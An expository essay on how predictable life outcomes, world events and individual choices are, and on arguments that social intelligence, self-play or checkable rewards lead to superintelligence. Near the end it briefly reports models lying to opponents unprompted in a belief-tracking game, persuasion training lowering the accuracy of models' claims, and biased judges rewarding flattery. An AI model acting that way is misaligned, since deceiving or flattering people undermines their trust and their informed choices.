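The Fragile Families Challenge gives the best evidence on how well anyone can predict the course of a person's life. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth and collected almost 13,000 variables about each by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked other researchers to use these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Nobody outside the project had seen these outcomes. By the deadline in 2017, 160 teams had submitted predictions.

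The best R² was about 20% for grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay for food or rent. It was only about 5% for eviction, the child's perseverance, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than the organisers' simple four-variable model, which used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

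Matthew Salganik, a sociologist who led the Challenge, was surprised that the scores were so low. In *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) recall that this surprise confused Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, who had no idea what the scores should have been. They suggest several reasons why life outcomes are hard to predict. Accidents and lottery wins can change a life without warning, and small misfortunes can build on each other, as when an eviction costs someone a job. The data may leave out something important, such as how aggressively a landlord evicts tenants. There may also be too few people to learn from, which Narayanan and Salganik call "the 8 billion problem".

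To find out which of these mattered, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published the results in 2024. They divided the error into two parts. One would remain even with unlimited families to learn from, because some things that mattered weren't in the survey or hadn't happened yet. The other comes from having too few families. The Challenge had about three variables for every family, so there were far too many possible patterns to test reliably. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

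Very different methods levelled off at about the same accuracy in the Challenge, as they did when predicting volunteers' sequences of zeros and ones, so a better algorithm would probably not have predicted much more accurately from the same data. This is weaker evidence about how well a modern AI system could predict from richer information, such as a long conversation with each family.

Six years ahead, a child's school grades are more predictable than the weather. The Challenge's R² of 20% for grades is poor next to the 78% for weather, but its predictions were made that far ahead. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day six years from now better than by giving the normal temperature for the date, which has an R² of about zero.

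How far an online post will spread is also easier to predict at some stages than at others. In 2016 Travis Martin, Duncan Watts and colleagues tried to predict how widely links on Twitter would spread, using information about the post and the person who posted it. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, and most of its success came from data on how widely the person's earlier posts had spread. In simulations, they found that even a forecaster with unlimited data would fall well short of perfect accuracy.

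Forecasters do better once a post has begun to spread. Justin Cheng and colleagues showed in 2014 that they could predict whether a photo on Facebook would double its number of shares with nearly 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the Music Lab, where early downloads strongly influenced which songs became hits.

### World events

Forecasting tournaments cover events such as elections and wars, and usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

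ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives the scores as 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

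Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with forecasts that people made in 2024. The institute has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and it agrees that these estimates get less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

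A more serious objection is that, on questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price, which is already a good forecast. A program that repeated the price would do about as well as the crowd that set it, without understanding anything about elections or wars. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared entrants with the price they were given. Of 527 forecasters on the site, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

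*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026, and found no improvement as models grew. It estimated that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models, but based this on only one round of human forecasts. So AI systems have become much better at forecasting events, but on these questions they have mostly caught up with the market, and nobody has yet shown that their forecasts contain information missing from the market price.

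In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so the AI forecasts aren't compared with old human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where zero means the teams are equal, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two results are statistical ties. Individual professionals still took the top four places, ahead of every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the site's separate open contest in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

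Now that AI roughly matches the best human forecasters, we will soon learn more about how accurate forecasts can get. If events are mostly unpredictable beyond what the best people can foresee, AI systems should level off near the human score. Daniel Reeves expects something like this. In a 2010 study he co-authored, prediction markets beat simple statistical models of American football games and film revenues by only 3 to 6%.

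Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for example through salary caps. In the football data, markets beat always guessing 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, whereas professionals on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitics. The post also roughly estimates how good an AI forecaster could become. If today's best human forecasters give a 50% chance to something that later happens, the best possible AI might have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. The post admits these are guesses, but they illustrate how a machine could be far better than any human forecaster and still be unsure about most things.

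### Individual people

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported simulating 1,052 Americans with a language model. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and the model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On a general social survey, the simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers, while the participants' second answers matched about 81% of their first. The well-known figure of 85% is 69 divided by 81.

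The 85% is the ratio of the simulations' accuracy to people's consistency with their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The best possible score on this measure can be above 100%, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of 118%. A simulation that scores 85% may therefore be further from the best possible score than it appears.

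The baseline is also high, as simulations given only basic facts about each person, such as age, race, gender and political views, scored 71%. The interviews raised this to 85%, a substantial gain, but most of the score doesn't depend on them. In economic games, where participants made decisions about money, the interviews did not clearly improve predictions over the basic facts alone.

A larger test in 2025 was less favourable. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.2, or an R² of 4%. A model can match most of people's answers and still have a low correlation, because nearly everyone answers many questions alike and a high correlation requires predicting who will differ.

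Park has a commercial interest in his claims about his company, Simile. In Latent Space's *Simulation*, he says leading general-purpose models score about 50 to 60% at predicting the behaviour of the general population, and 20 to 30% for some narrower groups, compared with 85% for his approach. It isn't clear that these numbers come from the same test. In his 2024 study, a general-purpose model given only basic facts about each person reached 71%. He may still be right that models need data on what people do as well as what they write online, and he says Simile runs experiments with real purchases to collect it.

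Other researchers have trained models directly on behaviour. The best known of these models is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices made by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a new person's earlier choices, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choice that person made next. The figure was about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task, and about 56% for Meta's original model.

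Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the descriptions of some tasks with an instruction to choose a particular option every time, but Centaur often kept predicting what people had chosen in the original task. That suggests it relies partly on patterns in the choices, which is fine for predicting similar experiments but risky for new ones. Simulating a person also seems harder than predicting their next choice. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play through whole experiments without any real choices to build on, its behaviour drifted away from people's.

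Be.FM, another 2025 model, was trained on economic games, surveys and behavioural research. It was tested partly on whether it reproduces the spread of choices in a population, which is easier than predicting each person's choice. If half of a group shares its money and half keeps it, a model can predict that split exactly and still get every individual's choice wrong.

Language models have done best at predicting the average results of experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments in the United States and asked it to predict how each treatment would change people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as that of the pooled guesses of more than 2,000 members of the public. The correlation was no lower for studies that hadn't been published when GPT-4 was trained, so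 the model wasn't just remembering the results. Newer models did better than older ones. But GPT-4 overstated the size of the effects and was much less accurate in large studies that compared many treatments, especially those that measured real-world behaviour.

Specialised training can help here too. Park and his colleagues trained a model on past social-science experiments. In 2025 they reported that its predictions were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the model they started from, and 13% closer than those of GPT-4o, a much more general system. General systems have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison may not hold today.

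### What stronger AI has improved

Stronger AI has clearly improved forecasts of the weather, world events and the results of survey experiments. It has helped a little with monthly share returns. Nobody has shown that it can reliably beat the price in a prediction market. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the more complex methods of the time were hardly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

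| Task | Horizon | Baseline | Best result | Date | Has stronger AI helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local temperature | 5 days | Normal for the season | R² of 78% (US Midwest) and 55% (Siberia) with a physics-based model | 2025 | Yes, errors about 10% lower |
| Record heat | 2 and 10 days | Physics-based forecasts | Errors 18–34% and 2–10% lower | 2026 | Yes |
| Share return | 5 seconds | No change | R² around 10% | 2022 | Unclear |
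| Share return | 1 month | Zero return | R² of 0.4% | 2020 | Slightly |
| Live cryptocurrency trading | 17 days | Holding bitcoin, roughly flat | 22% gain, but an average loss of 28% | 2025 | Not shown |
| Life outcomes at age 15 | 6 years | Four-variable model | R² of about 20% for two outcomes and 5% for four, slightly above the baseline | 2020 | Hardly, with the methods of 2017 |
| Spread of a Twitter link, before posting | Final size | Average spread | R² below 50% | 2016 | Unclear |
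| World events | One season | Professional forecasters | Statistical tie | Summer 2026 | Yes |
| ForecastBench market questions | Varies | Market price | No entrant reliably better | August 2026 | Not beyond the price |
| Survey answers of individuals | 2 weeks | 71%, from basic facts | 85% of people's own consistency | 2024 | Unclear, though interviews helped |
| Choices in psychology experiments | Next choice | 57%, from specialised models | 64% average probability | 2025 | Yes, with training on behaviour |
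| Effects in survey experiments | Before the results | Pooled guesses of the public | Correlation of 0.85 | 2024 | Yes |

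## The case that social intelligence leads to superintelligence

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best humans, but that alone doesn't make them generally intelligent. People who think social intelligence leads to superintelligence argue that a machine would have to become superintelligent to keep getting better at dealing with other agents. Their argument needs five premises, each of which rules out some tasks.

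1. Social tasks are hard. This excludes dealings so routine that a fixed rule covers them, like stopping at a red light.
2. They get harder as the other agents get more able. This excludes tasks that stay the same however good everyone becomes, like loading a dishwasher.
3. They contain structure that a learner can find. This excludes matching pennies against someone who tosses a fair coin.
4. Solving them takes general faculties, such as planning, abstraction and working out what is hidden. This excludes tasks that a narrow trick can master, like predicting volunteers' zeros and ones.
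5. Those faculties transfer to other fields. This excludes skills like that of a chess program that can do nothing but play chess.

Rising difficulty and learnable structure would take the learner past the human level, and general faculties that transfer would make it good at more than social life. A machine can pass the human level in one domain without becoming good at others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, improved through self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, point out that it kept finding strategies new to experts, but they add that this kind of self-play can't by itself lead to science that combines ideas from different fields.

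An opponent can also become harder to beat without giving you more to learn. In matching pennies, a better opponent plays more randomly, and a perfect one leaves no pattern to learn. The argument therefore requires social competition to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer can't yet predict, but could predict better after seeing more of what came before. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because once you know that it is noise, nothing it shows is new. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help you predict the next. A strong Go player is open-ended, since you can learn from each defeat and still lose the next game.

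### Humphrey on why apes are so clever

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The social function of intellect* (1976). Humphrey noted that apes solve difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory, but apparently nobody had seen them use this ability to the full on a practical problem in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. He asked what purpose their intellect served, if evolution doesn't maintain abilities that animals have no use for.

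Humphrey thought that toolmaking, the obvious explanation for intelligence, took mostly knowledge. Chimpanzees catch termites by poking probes into termite mounds. A researcher who tried this could not work out in advance which probe to use or how to twiddle it, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey reserved the term "creative intellect" for the ability to infer what will happen from a combination of events that one has never met before. He proposed that its chief role was to hold society together. He gave the example of Robinson Crusoe, who had a hard time alone on his island but, in his view, faced really difficult problems only after Man Friday arrived.

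His reason was that other animals respond to what you do. He compared social life to chess, where a player has to plan for each possible reply. Suppose you have three options at each turn and your partner has three replies. Looking four exchanges ahead then means considering 9⁴ = 6,561 paths, compared with 3⁴ = 81 if nothing responded. The evidence you have to plan with is also ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of your own actions.

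Humphrey thought this set up a ratchet. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding group, so an inherited trait that helps it outwit them will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. He expected the process to stop when social life took up too much time, because an animal that spends half the day socializing has to be twice as productive in the other half. A machine that could hold thousands of conversations at once might not reach that limit so soon.

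The weakest part of his case is the claim that the intelligence people developed for social life also created philosophy and science. Many of his examples show that intelligence failing outside social life. People bargain with the weather through prayer, and a gambler keeps betting on red because red has lost repeatedly, as if the roulette wheel would eventually respond. He thought the scientific method depended on people training themselves out of the habit of treating things like people. But he also suggested that farming and chemistry may have begun with a "fortunate misapplication of social intelligence", since a gardener and her plants adjust to each other a little as two people do. The idea is attractive, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

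He was also open about awkward cases, such as wolves, which have complex societies without seeming to have the intelligence to match, and orangutans, which may be the reverse. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill, and predicted that it would double as a test of high-level intelligence. (Later researchers have mostly compared the brain sizes of different species instead.)

*Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) agrees with Humphrey that reasoning and problem solving evolved as by-products of social intelligence, but denies that any intelligence is general. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. Those problems include endless ones with no pattern, so the theorems don't rule out competence across many unrelated tasks in the actual world, which is all that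 general intelligence means here.

### Rivals as teachers

Humphrey's ratchet is slow because it works through genes. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind applied similar reasoning to anything that adapts, including learning machines. An agent stops learning once it has mastered its environment, so researchers have to keep building new ones, which takes a lot of work. Leibo and colleagues call this practical difficulty, which motivated their paper, the "problem problem".

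Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much of the 19 × 19 board as possible with black stones. The solution is a ring of 72 stones along the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the game becomes ordinary Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

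Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, or automatic curriculum. Each player's improvement sets the next task for the other, so nobody has to design the tasks. The tasks also tend to stay at a useful level, because an agent that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that training against a much weaker opponent teaches an agent almost nothing. Under the Elo rating model used in chess, an improvement that raises an agent's chance of beating an equal from 50% to 51% raises its chance against a much weaker player from 99% to only 99.04%, which is hardly noticeable. A beginner who plays only grandmasters also learns little, because she loses whatever she does.

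Cooperation can also create a series of challenges. Suppose villagers share a pasture, and each gains by grazing one more cow although the grass is running out. They can agree on fines, but everyone would rather leave the enforcement to somebody else. If they hire watchmen to enforce the fines, someone has to check that the watchmen do their job. Leibo and colleagues think that solving one such dilemma generally creates another. These problems seem more likely than Go to require general faculties, because designing a working institution takes some understanding of farming, money and law as well as people.

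### New data and three kinds of society

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating new data. They point out that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped lead to quantum physics. Naively training a model on its own output makes the model worse, because rare cases tend to disappear from the data. A single agent learning by trial and error in a small, unchanging world settles into a routine and stops seeing anything new. Other agents keep changing the world, so there is always something new to learn from. The paper describes three forms of social structure that could sustain this supply of new data.

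In collective living, the simplest case, agents affect each other just by being nearby, without needing to know who is who. Crowding pushes some of them to look for resources that the others have missed. Arms races also push agents to adapt, as when faster cheetahs favour faster prey, which favour even faster cheetahs. But this kind of competition tends to settle into a fixed state or a cycle, and it often can't reach outcomes that require cooperation.

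Animals that recognise each other can return favours, which makes it worth learning to cheat, then to detect cheats, then to avoid detection. Researchers call this Machiavellian intelligence, though Byrne (2018) stresses that the idea covers friendship and reconciliation as much as deception. Some monkeys, for instance, groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. Relationships also let animals learn by imitation. But imitation only spreads what somebody already does, and when inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators can do so much better than inventors that invention declines.

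The third form, a major transition, occurs when a group becomes a unit in its own right, as cells did when they formed bodies. The larger unit can then shape what its members experience so that they specialise and cooperate. This risks making the members simpler. Ants and other colonial insects, for example, have evolved specialised castes with smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see human culture as an exception, because language lets knowledge build up over generations while people remain individuals who move between many overlapping groups.

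They think a system that combined all these mechanisms would be more likely to keep innovating than one that used any of them alone, but they acknowledge that existing multi-agent algorithms did not manage it, so this is more a research proposal than a finding. The double-slit example also fits the proposal rather badly. However many agents discuss the nature of light, none will learn the result until somebody does the experiment. A society can provide reasons to run the experiment and people to argue about the result, but the new data come from the experiment itself. The need for new data therefore seems to support interacting with the world at least as much as interacting with other agents.

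### A society as the superintelligence

In a different version of the claim, the superintelligence is a society, and no single member has to be superintelligent. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call the familiar picture of one machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so in that respect the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was.

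Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the pattern. Agents can already copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and recombine the results, and they foresee billions of people working with hundreds of billions of such agents. They describe even single reasoning models as small societies, because their reasoning includes internal debate. They therefore want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them.

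In his 2025 book, *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that life has always been a kind of computation, and that its great advances came when separate organisms merged and cooperated. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported, he compared these mergers to two computers that start working together and become a parallel computer. According to the Berkman Klein Center's abstract for a talk on the book, the cooperation that arises when agents model each other can set off "intelligence explosions".

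Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, believes that superintelligence already exists in systems such as markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities (Columbia Data Science Institute, *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here*, 2025). He argues that these systems depend both on what people believe and on their knowing what others believe. If propaganda destroys that shared knowledge, a society can lose the ability to act together even if each member is well informed.

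A market on its own is a narrow intelligence, so examples like Weyl's fit the usual definition of superintelligence only if we count everything the people in them do. If we do, the claim that social intelligence leads to superintelligence is already true, but we can no longer use it to work out what a machine would have to learn.

The historical argument of Evans and colleagues is more useful, but it has a gap. Joining minds together was so important for humans partly because individual brains couldn't keep growing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the same point when they say that language relaxed the physical limits on brain size. Engineers can add more processors and memory to an AI system, so the fact that evolution took the social route doesn't show that they must. The two versions may also be hard to tell apart in practice. If one system splits into a thousand copies, solves a problem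 and merges them again, it isn't obvious whether a society or a single mind solved it.

### What the rocket and the share price add

The contrast between the rocket and the share price supports, at most, this argument's premises that social tasks are hard and that able opponents make them harder. It provides no evidence that the abilities involved are general or that they transfer. An hourly share price also has little structure to learn.

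The collective version is about what groups can achieve, so the contrast in what a single forecaster finds difficult doesn't support it at all. Agüera y Arcas considers the rocket one of the triumphs of social life.

### When arms races cycle or stall

One objection to the premise that social tasks keep getting harder is that agents can keep adapting to each other without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and describe it as an automatic curriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

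Most games are partly like this. Suppose program A beats program B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If we average each program's results, counting a zero against itself, A gets a rating of 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1. From the ratings alone, we would expect A to beat B by 1, B to beat C by 1, and A to beat C by 2. Subtracting these expected margins from the real ones leaves a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options is the sum of a part that depends on skill and a cyclic part.

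A learner that only has to beat its latest opponent can go from C to B to A and then back to C, the worst of the three. If it has to beat its last two opponents, it can't return to C, because C loses to B. Larger differences in skill can also prevent this. If the ratings were 5, 0 and −5, with the same cycle added, A would beat both B and C.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, found that the games people enjoy tend to have few ways to play extremely badly, a huge variety of mediocre strategies that beat each other in cycles, and few ways to play extremely well. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player uses stones to spell out a serial number on half of the board, and the two numbers determine who is to lose. Nobody plays like that, so the longest cycles are among strategies that a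 serious learner would soon abandon.

The paper also gives a condition that guarantees progress. It sorts strategies into levels and proves that if a learner's opponents include every strategy at one level, any strategy that beats them all must belong to a higher level. In simulations of nine real games, training against small populations of opponents led to cycling, but above a critical population size it nearly always reached the best strategies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that 50 opponents were enough in simulations based on games from online chess sites.

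Adding more opponents doesn't help in a game where strategies only beat one another in cycles and none is better overall. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, the variety of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing at higher levels of play. Dividing a campaign budget among districts looks a lot like Blotto. Czarnecki and colleagues say that such games may not matter much for AI, because people don't play them for fun, but elections and price wars matter even though people don't fight them for fun. The reassuring results for chess may therefore not carry over to the social contests that matter most.

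Remembering old opponents also has a drawback. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write programs that try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. When each new program had to face the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the last, the number of cycles fell by 77%. The programs got better against human-written opponents they hadn't met before, even when each new program had to face only the last winner. But their behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because the newest rival makes up a smaller share of the opposition each time, so beating it matters less.

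An arms race can also stall because the game has few new strategies left to discover. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that this happens in two-player contests, where only a few styles remain at the highest level, and conclude that lasting innovation needs richer forms of interaction. Even a very large set of tasks may not be enough. Hughes and colleagues describe an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks but stopped showing much new behavior after about a month, because neither the tasks nor its neural network was rich enough.

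An arms race keeps producing new abilities only if skill matters more than style, the learner faces enough different opponents of about its own ability, and the game keeps growing. Leibo and colleagues think humans escaped the cycle of rediscovering old solutions because their exceptionally long cultural memory lets them build on those solutions instead. In a large population, a skill is less likely to be lost when one master craftsman dies. Human societies also keep changing the game by inventing new institutions and technologies. That makes a whole society a more promising training ground than any board game, but much of the curriculum then comes from what people learn about the physical world.

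## The case that other routes lead there

Mathematics, like competition with rivals, provides problems that keep getting harder, and its supply is endless. If a machine can become superintelligent by working on them, social intelligence doesn't have to drive its progress. The machine would still need to be good with people to count as superintelligent, but it could acquire that skill along the way.

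### Answers a computer can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an answer that a computer can check, such as a proof or a program that can be tested. In one common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The training program then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

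If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. But a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and training then strongly reinforces whatever it did in the successful attempt. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn to solve problems that no human has solved.

Negotiation gives a much worse signal. Suppose a woman sells her car for $9,000. If the buyer would have paid $10,000, she could have done better, but he has no reason to tell her. She can't try 16 approaches on the same buyer either, because he will remember the first. People may also disagree about what counts as success, for example if a dealer gets a high price but the customer never comes back. It can take years to find out whether someone handled a friendship well, and the two friends may judge it differently.

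Noise alone slows learning considerably. Suppose one approach works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, but the judge of each result is wrong in 30% of cases. The better approach will seem to work 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time and the other 50%, so the visible difference shrinks from ten points to four. The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs about six times as many. If the judge is biased, for example towards flattery, more trials don't help, because the learner gets better at flattering instead.

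Some social tasks have checkable answers. For example, a model can predict what a person chose in a past experiment, and a computer can compare the prediction with the record. Forecasts of world events are checkable too, but each event happens only once, so a good forecast of 70% will look wrong three times in ten. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that, unlike a mathematical problem, a forecast also has no single correct line of reasoning to check it against.

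*RFEval* (2026), which compares differently trained versions of two small models, suggests that rewarding only the final answer can produce accurate answers with incoherent reasoning. Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

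### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

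The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). It came without a conventional paper, but the next day independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. People still had to check that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to follow the argument. It would be hard to find a social achievement that strangers could verify in a day without understanding how it worked.

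According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude's work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where two ideas could perhaps be combined. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That counts against the view that AI systems can only recombine what people have already thought of.

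*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists other results of this kind. AI systems have settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Computers can check much of this work too, by running tests on the new program or trying to exploit a flaw.

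These results are strong evidence that a machine can surpass the best humans without a rival to learn from, but they don't show that it can do so in fields where nobody has a good checker. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a system that was superhuman only at mathematics and software would not be superintelligent, just as AlphaGo is not.

AI research is one checkable field that could help with all the others, though. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's errors or a new program runs faster. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. It has also found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training a model. If better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could accelerate without any social competition between the systems.

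Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. But these AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the acceleration would continue or fade.

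### Social skill as a by-product

The early evidence that models might gain social skill from other training came from false-belief stories, like the one about the girl who moves her brother's chocolate. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, and argued that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to the stories made earlier models do much worse. The standard tests were also probably in the training data, so a model could have learned the answers without learning to track beliefs.

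*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game designed to avoid this. The model reads about people who enter and leave a room while others move objects between a bag, a box and a basket. It is then told who must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that person's team a point. The model can tell someone what a container holds, ask a question or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. If the person answering is a teammate who missed a change, the model should tell him. If he already knows, it should pass. If the person answering is an opponent, it should pass or lie.

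Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest matched the human players at tracking what others knew and whose side they were on, but couldn't tell when they themselves lacked information. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, and some lied to opponents without being told to.

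He also made the stories longer. For models that acted immediately, adding events that didn't affect anyone's knowledge made little consistent difference, but adding changes in what people knew or believed reduced their accuracy. This is good evidence that the models were tracking beliefs instead of matching familiar stories. "Human level" is only a rough description, because the study had ten human players, recruited through online groups for people interested in AI safety.

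Broader tests show more gaps. *CogToM* (2026), which has over 8,000 questions of 46 types, found that 22 models, including GPT-5.1, were much better at some types than others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 test based on conversations between characters with different information. Even strong models did worse than people on it, especially at recognising false beliefs. The survey also reports that training on generated theory-of-mind stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points on that kind of problem. So general training had given models some of this ability but left a lot for targeted training to add.

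Persuasion follows a similar pattern. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In debates where GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write political messages and showed them to almost 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage came mostly from writing coherently and staying on topic.

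In a later study with nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg's team found that training a model to persuade could make it up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger effect than personalising its arguments had. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, an example of what can go wrong when a model is rewarded for people's reactions.

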